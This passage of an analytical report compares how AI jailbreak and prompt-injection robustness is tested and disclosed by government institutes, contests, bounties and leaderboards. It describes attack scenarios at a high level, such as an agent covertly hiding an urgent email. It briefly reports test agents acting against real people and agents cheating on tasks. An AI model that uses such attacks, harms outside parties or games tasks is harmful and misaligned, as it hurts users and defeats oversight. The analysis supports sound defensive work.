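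How testers get access explains much of the difference in naming. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the files that contain the trained model, so CAISI could download them without permission. Waiting for a fix would also have been pointless because, as AISI notes, a developer cannot patch weights that other people already hold, and anyone who has them can remove the model's trained refusals with few resources. Testers can access an American company's closed model before release only if the company agrees, and the company can fix what they find.

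A government institute has no fees to protect, but its government may still prefer some results to others for political reasons. The US Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek findings as proof of American superiority and a warning against relying on foreign AI.

### Who grants access

CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. By May 2026 both companies had updated their terms, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, President Trump ordered the creation of a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said later that month that the process did not exist yet, although the White House was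 already asking the company to stagger a release.

The planned review will cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). If so, American officials will examine closed models privately before release, while open-weight models will be tested publicly after release, if at all. That would reinforce the difference in naming, even if nobody intended it.

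AISI's access depended on the US government as well as the companies. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American officials had tested them. A senior official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model and that "they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that US systems were secure before partners received the models.

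The companies did not object to the US administration's request, and Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which drew partly on Politico. The administration dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

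OpenAI and Anthropic had already launched some of these models, so AISI could in principle have attacked them as an ordinary customer. But that way it would have lost the chance to find flaws before release, and probably the access to the safeguards' inner workings that makes its tests so efficient.

Problems in AISI's own tests have also interrupted its work. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most testing only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Few organisations can do this work, so a pause at one noticeably reduces how much testing gets done.

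### Testers whom the developers choose

OpenAI also uses private red teams. Four organisations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, and could see nearly as much of the safeguards as AISI could. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It does not name the organisations or state their fees in its account of the tests.

The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks in its own search for jailbreaks, and tested the best universal jailbreak on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10%, and after further repairs 0%. AISI's findings, in the same document, give a very different impression. Without them, a reader would conclude from the company's figures and the note about the private testers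 that the safeguards were close to impenetrable.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model capable enough to be useful. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attack code, and the company says it acted on them. The card's discussion of safeguard testing doesn't mention AISI.

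There is good evidence that Astra was harder to break than GPT-5.6. It resisted 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI built that set to beat earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement, but half the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used in training. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6. Astra also blocked 4.7% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6.

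None of this shows how Astra would have fared against the team that broke GPT-5.6 in every round. AISI may not have tested Astra's safeguards, perhaps because of its pause, or it may have tested them without OpenAI publishing the result. Readers cannot tell which happened, and Grossman's buyers would have the same problem if some sellers had never counted their apples. A commitment to state in every system card whether AISI had tested the safeguards, and for how long, would remove the ambiguity without revealing any attack.

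OpenAI values its long relationships with private testers because the testers learn its policies and refine their attacks from one launch to the next. This experience is an advantage because the work depends so much on skill. But these relationships also give testers the same reason Gujarat's auditors had to avoid upsetting a regular client.

Two newer arrangements give outsiders more freedom to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

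OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. Such a request is less restrictive than a veto, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse.

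These terms are better than those of most private testing, but buyers probably won't learn much about jailbreaks from the tests done under them. For GPT-5.6, METR measured how long a software task the model could complete alone, and Apollo looked for deception and sabotage. Transluce and Goodfire are best known for tools that examine how models behave and what goes on inside them. These four testers have the strongest right to publish, but they mainly study what a model might do by itself, while jailbreak robustness concerns what a determined user can make it do.

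Funding for the testing also varies. Taxpayers fund the two institutes. METR has traditionally refused payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The private red teams work for the developer on undisclosed terms.

### Audits that companies have promised or must have

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The agreement implements a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards.

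Illinois has gone further, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. No other US state had required this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than any one model's safeguards, because the model's successor would often be released before the audit. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and Astra on 3 September.

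The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to requiring tests of the models themselves. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models' most serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent assessment if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The second exception could matter a lot for jailbreaks, because few people can attack these systems well. Signatories send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

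All three schemes could include serious red-teaming. They could also end up checking only that a developer has a policy, follows it and keeps good records. Those checks would be worthwhile, but they wouldn't show how hard the developer's models are to jailbreak.

### The case for confidentiality

Secrecy is useful while a jailbreak still works. When a New York Times reporter watched AISI's red team get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, the newspaper agreed not to name the product, according to The Star's version of the article, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Naming it could have led malicious users to a weak system.

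This argument is much stronger for attack details than for a model's name and how long it took to break. The same article reports that the team had recently broken ChatGPT in about six hours, and that figure would not help anyone repeat the attack. A ranking would still show attackers which model to try first. But attackers can already try several models and swap tips, while a typical buyer has no similar way to learn how the models compare.

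Access may also depend on confidentiality. A developer that expected a bad headline after every test might stop inviting testers, or show them less of its safeguards, and everyone would lose the repairs that testing leads to. This risk matters because both institutes depend on developers' goodwill, but OpenAI's behaviour suggests that it is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI gave AISI detailed access to GPT-5.6 after the GPT-5.5 result became public, and let it test Astra as well. Other developers may be more sensitive to bad publicity, and the public would rarely hear about a test that a company had declined.

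A compromise already exists in software security, where researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. AISI has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting such disclosure practices to AI safeguards. But 90 days would be too long for buyers. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's flagship for only 56 days before Astra replaced it, so a result withheld for 90 days after launch would have described the previous model. It would fit the pace of releases better to publish at launch how many hours the safeguards took to break, and the technical details later or never.

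How much harm this secrecy does depends on who would act on the results. For misuse, that is mainly officials, who can learn the results in private. Secrecy does more harm for prompt injection, where customers themselves might switch products. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were prompt injection flaws, and OpenAI could safely tell its customers about them once it had fixed them.

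## Public red-teaming competitions and bug bounties

Government institutes have published almost nothing that compares models from different American companies. Public contests do offer such comparisons, at least for prompt injection, because the organisers put models from rival developers online and pay members of the public to break them. Developers also run bug bounties, but these cover one company's product and mostly concern misuse, and bounty results are much harder for a buyer to see.

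### How a contest works

Gray Swan runs the largest contests on a website called the Arena. In March and April 2025, it held a large contest in attacking AI agents with the AI Security Institute. Entrants used a chat window to try to make an agent with simulated tools do any of 44 forbidden things, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. They could work on the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. An AI judge assessed each break, and the institute's staff heard appeals.

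Gray Swan (2025) awarded $171,800 to 161 people in a contest where entrants knew the models only by code names such as Polaris and Vega. It gave prizes for the most breaks, for being the first to break a particular model on a particular task, and for catching models that refused harmless requests.

A second contest, in late 2025, covered only prompt injection and defined a break more strictly. In most scenarios, software checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge then checked that its reply gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The attacker wins if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues explain in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that users tend to see only the final reply, so a customer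 could be attacked this way and never find out.

The rules make attacks harder for entrants than for real attackers in some ways and easier in others. Before the Arena's 2026 relaunch, Gray Swan banned automated tools and didn't let entrants share jailbreaks until it had awarded the prizes, restrictions that real attackers don't face. But entrants in the prompt injection contest could read the whole conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action would count, which a real attacker would usually have to guess.

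### What the rankings showed

| Contest | Models | Entrants | Attempts | Breaks | Prizes | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, spring 2025 | 22 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | $171,800 | 1.5% to 6.5% |
| Prompt injection, late 2025 | 13 | 464 | 272,000 | 8,648 | $40,000 | 0.5% to 8.5% |

Entrants broke every model in both contests. In the agent contest, they broke every model on every task, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The top five entrants tied at 924 breaks each, the score for breaking 21 models on all 44 tasks, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed.

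The ranking therefore depended on how often attacks worked. Anthropic's models took the first three places. Entrants broke the top-ranked model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, about once in 68 attempts. They broke the lowest-ranked model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, about once in 15.

The models differed more in the prompt injection contest. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about once in 200 attempts, and in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about once in 12 attempts, and in every scenario. CAISI, which helped analyse the data, concluded in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests like this can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt.

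Success rates could differ because better attackers chose certain models. Dziemian and colleagues made this less likely by giving each entrant a different random set of code names for the models, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. They also reran some of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The gap between the strongest and weakest models therefore looks real.

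The contest's results were also out of date almost at once. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the saved attacks on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer who avoided Google because of the contest would have been judging it by its previous model. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning modes switched off, which isn't how every customer uses them.

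Developers help to pay for these contests, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the prompt injection paper. This is less worrying than a factory paying its own auditor, because the entrants earn money by breaking models and have no reason to go easy on a sponsor. Sponsors may have more influence over what the public sees. In the agent contest, Gray Swan left seven models anonymous in the results at their developers' request. Those models finished between ninth and eighteenth, so the eight best models were all named. But the four worst were named too, and some of the models in the contest were unreleased, so this isn't clear evidence that developers were hiding failures. The results of the prompt injection contest named all 13 models.

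### Bigger prizes and fewer people who can win them

Gray Swan held the prompt injection contest at least five more times between January and August 2026, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model. In October it relaunched the Arena with Indirect Prompt Injection Black, a contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants attacked models inside the kind of agent software that companies ship. The dates fit the November contest on Gray Swan's public tracker, in which no listed model resisted every attack either.

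In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, described how red-teaming had changed. In the first Arena contest, in September 2024, attackers broke the weakest models within minutes and usually broke even those from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. The best entrant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said that fewer people were now both able and willing to do it. A falling success rate could therefore mean that models have improved or that the pool of attackers has become weaker. Gray Swan has added training challenges for beginners, which should increase the number of attackers but may lower their average skill.

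Gray Swan can open these contests to almost any adult because the harm is simulated. An entrant who hijacks an agent steals made-up data from a simulated inbox. A contest to get instructions for a biological weapon couldn't work this way, because a winning entry would contain the instructions. Developers handle that kind of jailbreak through bounties with much stricter terms.

### Company bounties

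In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single technique. Nobody succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), but the prototype safeguards refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

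In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and let anyone attack it. This time it set eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The system held for five days. In the last two days, four entrants got through every question, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000 and published their names. The challenge drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on it.

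Some features of the challenge favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a real weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

Rewards have since gone up. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 in 2025. The top reward later reached $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get a model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and it repeated the offer that autumn. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required only five answers for the same reward. That July, OpenAI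 doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose participants by application or invitation, look for relevant experience, and grade the submissions themselves. Both require a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that Anthropic's bars participants from revealing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which began after the model was suspended, pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a nondisclosure agreement.

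### What an unclaimed prize shows

A large prize that nobody wins seems like good evidence of strong safeguards, but less so if only the first winner gets paid, because each person then has less incentive to try. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, a $50,000 prize pays for 250 hours of work, so anyone who expected to find a universal jailbreak faster than that would have reason to try. If ten equally good people compete for that one prize, each can expect $5,000 on average, which pays for 25 hours.

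The AI Security Institute's testers have often needed less than 25 hours to jailbreak a model, including the better defended model in their 2025 comparison. If a bounty on a similar system went unclaimed, the most likely explanation might be that nobody as skilled as the institute's team had entered.

How much a buyer should infer from an unclaimed prize depends on who tried to win it and whether the buyer would have heard about a win. Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and skilled attackers would win the prize 80% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. If they try and nobody wins, the chance that the system is strong rises from 50% to 82%. If there was only a one-in-five chance that any skilled attackers took part, that chance rises only to 54%. If the developer would have kept quiet about a winner, hearing nothing leaves the chance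 at 50%.

Confidential bounties are close to that last case, because only the developer may announce that someone has won. Anthropic published both of its early results, which makes them unusually informative. In one announcement, it reported no winner in 3,000 hours and launched a public challenge, which produced a winner a week later. The prototype might have been the stronger system, since it refused more and had a longer list of questions to protect. But a buyer who took "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" to mean that one would be extremely hard to find would have been wrong about the version Anthropic could deploy.

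Low pay may explain some of this. Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that entrants spent on the public challenge, and most entrants earned nothing. People who can break leading models can probably find better-paid work.

A lack of payouts is also hard to interpret when the rules are narrow. OpenAI's separate bounty for flaws such as prompt injection in its agents had rewarded only six findings when *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* was published. An attack had to work at least half the time to qualify. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already robust, but also suggests that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was reading its rules strictly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which submissions it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

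### Complaints about the current system

Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, think bounties protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to decide that a submission isn't serious. They often grade against criteria that researchers can't see, and the same jailbreak may count as severe at one company and trivial at another. FAR.AI has good contacts at the leading developers, but Gleave finds that they dispute how severe its results are and don't promise to act on them.

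The confidentiality terms can also hinder repairs. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a participant who has reported it to one company may not be allowed to warn the others.

Many people who find a jailbreak have no suitable way to report it. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies would rather not have a written record of a danger, because a plaintiff could use it to show negligence. That motive is plausible, but poor staffing would also explain the lack of replies.

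### Why developers want secrecy

Bounties raise the same worry as the institutes' tests, that attackers will copy a jailbreak before the developer blocks it. Any answers from the jailbreak that have been posted online may remain dangerous even after it is blocked. Developers also have a reason to vet participants in a biology bounty, because those who succeed will obtain information that the company is trying to keep from the public.

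Another reason Google gives for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty is that fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. A bounty suits a flaw that an engineer can patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reasoning because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic likewise expects to adapt its classifiers quickly to new attacks.

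As with the institutes' results, these reasons don't justify permanently withholding the bare fact that a system was jailbroken. In 2025, Anthropic announced within days that its system had been jailbroken and described the winning strategies in general terms.

### Proposed remedies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected companies immediately. Each developer would publish a severity rubric detailed enough for an outside biologist or security specialist to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and the overruling would appear in published statistics.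 Anthropic has already published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them on one scale, notify every affected company and pay researchers from a fund financed by developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre, though the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

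A clearinghouse would give buyers named results that no developer had graded, which neither the institutes nor the bounties reliably provide. Its counts would need careful reading, because a popular model would attract more reports than an obscure one with worse safeguards. The time researchers spent on each successful attack would be a better guide to robustness, if they recorded it honestly. A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal.

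Another proposal avoids the need for secrecy by giving attackers a harmless target. A developer would announce that its model will never write, for example, a story set in Victorian England, and would invite anyone to prove it wrong. Because a successful attack would harm no one, people could take part without vetting and publish everything. An independent platform could verify a success without revealing the technique to the developer, which would stop the developer from blocking each attack as it appeared and claiming to have solved the underlying problem.

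The method behind Anthropic's classifiers would make such a target fairly easy to set up. The company writes a list of what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and what isn't, such as recipes for mustard gas, and then generates training examples from it. To create the target, it could add mustard recipes to the banned items.

A harmless target is useful only if it is about as hard to protect as the real one. Blocking a single swear word would prove nothing, because a simple filter can do it. A developer could also cheat by defending the harmless target much more heavily than anything else, especially if its reputation depended on the result. An outside body could reduce this risk by choosing the target at short notice and limiting how much the developer spent on defending it. Even then, the test would measure how well the developer builds safeguards in general, and could miss a weakness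 in the classifier that guards against biological weapons, because legitimate and forbidden requests overlap far more in biology than in stories about Victorian England.

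## Robustness leaderboards and safety ratings

Public contests mostly measure prompt injection, but in 2026 three organisations began to rank named models on misuse. FAR.AI published its ranking in July, and Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis followed on 1 December. All three rankings are free to read. They help readers spot weak safeguards but are much less useful for choosing between the strongest systems.

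### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI applied its method of pricing universal jailbreaks to the flagship models of four developers. Timm and colleagues put the price at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They failed to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated the price for each at more than $14,000. That is at least 240 times the price for Grok and 50 times the price for Gemini.

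The comparison was fairly even-handed. FAR.AI sent the same messages to every model through its developer's paid service. It mostly ran the models at or near their highest reasoning setting, because models that reason for longer are usually harder to jailbreak. The exceptions were the two winners, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which faced the first round of attacks at a medium setting that, if anything, put them at a disadvantage.

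Grok and Gemini's poor results were also not due to their developers allowing such answers. Half of the 360 test requests asked for specific technical information with almost no innocent use, and outside specialists reviewed them. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose. The specialists disagreed more about the requests on chemistry and explosives, but without a jailbreak the models refused almost all of those too.

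FAR.AI was less careful in its publicity. According to its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every subject tested. But in the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one of the five subjects, and the jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in only one. An attacker interested only in cyberattacks would pay about $24. FAR.AI also did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate, though it doubts that doing so would change the models' ranking.

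The leaderboard covers only closed models, so a model's absence from it is not evidence that the model is robust. In a separate test, *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI found that a jailbreak posted on social media for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the newer, open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but no second round seems to have appeared by early December. By then OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had released newer models than the ones it ranked.

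### A minimum standard

FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. The standard requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any jailbreak in FAR.AI's pool, or any easily discovered combination of them, from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Every defence needed to meet the standard is publicly described and already used by more than one developer.

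The standard is deliberately one-sided. Failing it means a model lacks protection that competitors have shown to be practical, but a model that passes may still be easy to break in some other way. The test does separate products, since two of the four flagships pass and two fail.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for the models they buy. They would first have to define "reasonable" safeguards and an "easy" discovery. They would also need to set a limit on false positives, which neither the standard nor FAR.AI's prices account for.

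If the standard succeeds, the leaderboard will become less informative. Once every developer has blocked the attacks in the pool, every model will have a price of "more than $14,000", and FAR.AI will need harder attacks to tell the models apart. It plans to revise both the standard and the tests.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan launched its tracker with 17 benchmarks. Two measure how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and each covers 54 models. Gray Swan collects attacks through its public contests and scores each model by the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

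On these two benchmarks, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst on the tracker. An open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was also the easiest to break in Gray Swan's November contest, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest.

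The tracker is much more current than FAR.AI's leaderboard. Its newest reports, on Gemini 4 Neon and the two GPT-6.2 models, were about two weeks old at the launch. A fixed set of attacks is quick to run on a new model, whereas FAR.AI's method involves hundreds of thousands of prompts.

A reader could easily take the wrong result from the tracker, because Faisal's article is mainly about a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on that benchmark, but a model that rarely cheats may still be easy to jailbreak.

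### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Of the three new rankings, the one from Artificial Analysis has the clearest commercial purpose, which is to help users and decision-makers choose a model. It combines four existing public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether a model still refuses when the request uses a common jailbreak technique. The company plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

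The index is also the only one of the three whose main score penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. But the score combines this penalty with the refusal rate for harmful requests, so it can hide large differences.

Suppose the score were a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 71% of harmless ones would score 89.7, as would a model that refused 85% and answered 99%. The second model would be much more pleasant to use, but it would answer harmful requests 15 times as often.

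Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and postponed malicious tool calls, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions with the software it controls. A company worried about someone hijacking its email assistant will therefore learn little from the index so far.

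### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models and is meant for specialists and the public. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. A panel of seven outside experts then gave the letter grades. Anthropic came first in July with a C+, while SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

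Jailbreak robustness makes up only a small part of these grades, mainly under Current Harms, a category with nine headings. Four headings are benchmarks run by other organisations, and a fifth covers whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. The other four are watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use. One of the benchmarks is HELM Safety, which Stanford researchers launched in 2024 to compare models on standard safety tests.

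The experts chose their own weights within each category, so a reader can't infer a jailbreak result from a grade. For example, the panel criticized Anthropic's reported military work, which may have lowered the company's grade even though that work doesn't affect how hard Claude is to jailbreak. The institute also relies mostly on public documents and a company survey, and acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

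| Ranking | What it scores | Coverage | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard (July 2026) | Estimated price of finding a universal jailbreak | Four closed models | Nonprofit |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (December 2026) | Chance of a break in one attempt | 54 models on chemical and biological misuse | Security company |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index (December 2026) | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Dozens of models, open and closed | Benchmarking company |
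| AI Safety Index (July 2026) | Experts' grades for safety practices | Nine companies | Nonprofit |

### Whether the rankings agree

Security vendors also publish rankings, aimed at the businesses that buy their products. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, for example, include a score for how well a model resists common jailbreaks and prompt injections. F5 Labs ranked two Claude models first and second on that score and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 High third.

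| Developer | Price of a universal jailbreak (FAR.AI) | Current Harms grade (Future of Life Institute) | Result for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) | B− | First on F5's list (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| OpenAI | Over $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | C | 1.4% chemical, 2.9% biological at Gray Swan (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | $278 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | C | 5.7% chemical, 6.2% biological at Gray Swan (Gemini 4 Neon) |
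| SpaceXAI | $58 (Grok 4.5) | F | Third on F5's list (Grok 4.7 High) |

FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found OpenAI's models harder to break than Google's, but they disagree about how much. FAR.AI's prices differ at least fiftyfold, while Gray Swan's rates differ about fourfold for chemical weapons and twofold for biological ones. Google may have improved its safeguards between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Neon, but the two methods could also give different gaps for the same pair of models. Under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, a jailbreak that works on 74% of requests does not count, so a model whose best jailbreaks fall just short of the threshold will look far stronger than one whose best jailbreaks just reach it.

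The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI and Google the same grade for Current Harms, but their models could still differ in jailbreak robustness. Most of the grade concerns other things, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

The results for Grok are harder to reconcile. Grok 4.5 was the weakest of FAR.AI's four models, yet Grok 4.7 came third on F5's much longer list. Reasoning settings probably don't explain the difference. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-message attacks by about 45 percentage points in Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a test of 15 models, but FAR.AI had already used Grok 4.5's highest reasoning setting. Either SpaceXAI improved its safeguards or F5's common attacks are easier to resist than FAR.AI's combinations. Only a test of both versions with the same attacks could show which.

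The number of messages an attacker may send can also change the result. In Cisco's tests, single-message attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3% against GPT-5.4. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 11% and 25%. The success rates for the two kinds of attack differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, and some models resisted the longer attacks better. A buyer whose product allows long conversations should therefore give little weight to a single-message ranking.

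The rankings also use different definitions of a serious jailbreak. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale in November 2026. It would grade each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Although the scale would grade jailbreaks rather than models, testers who adopted it could at least count the same things.

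GPT-5.6 is at the top of FAR.AI's table, having resisted all of the candidate jailbreaks in July, but the AI Security Institute had broken it in every round before launch and expected more testing to find further jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues say they left out adaptive attacks because these are too expensive to run across thousands of candidates, and concede that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard therefore gives strong evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had weak safeguards, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 had strong ones.

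### Training to the test

The Artificial Analysis index is the most exposed to developers who train on known attacks, because four of its five tests are public. Gray Swan keeps its test items private. FAR.AI has described its types of attack but withheld some attacks, and its pool has too many combinations for a developer to memorise the right answers.

Training against FAR.AI's whole pool of attacks would be harder to call cheating, since FAR.AI wants developers to block all of them. But the safeguards might still fail against an attack outside the pool, and the published price would not show this.

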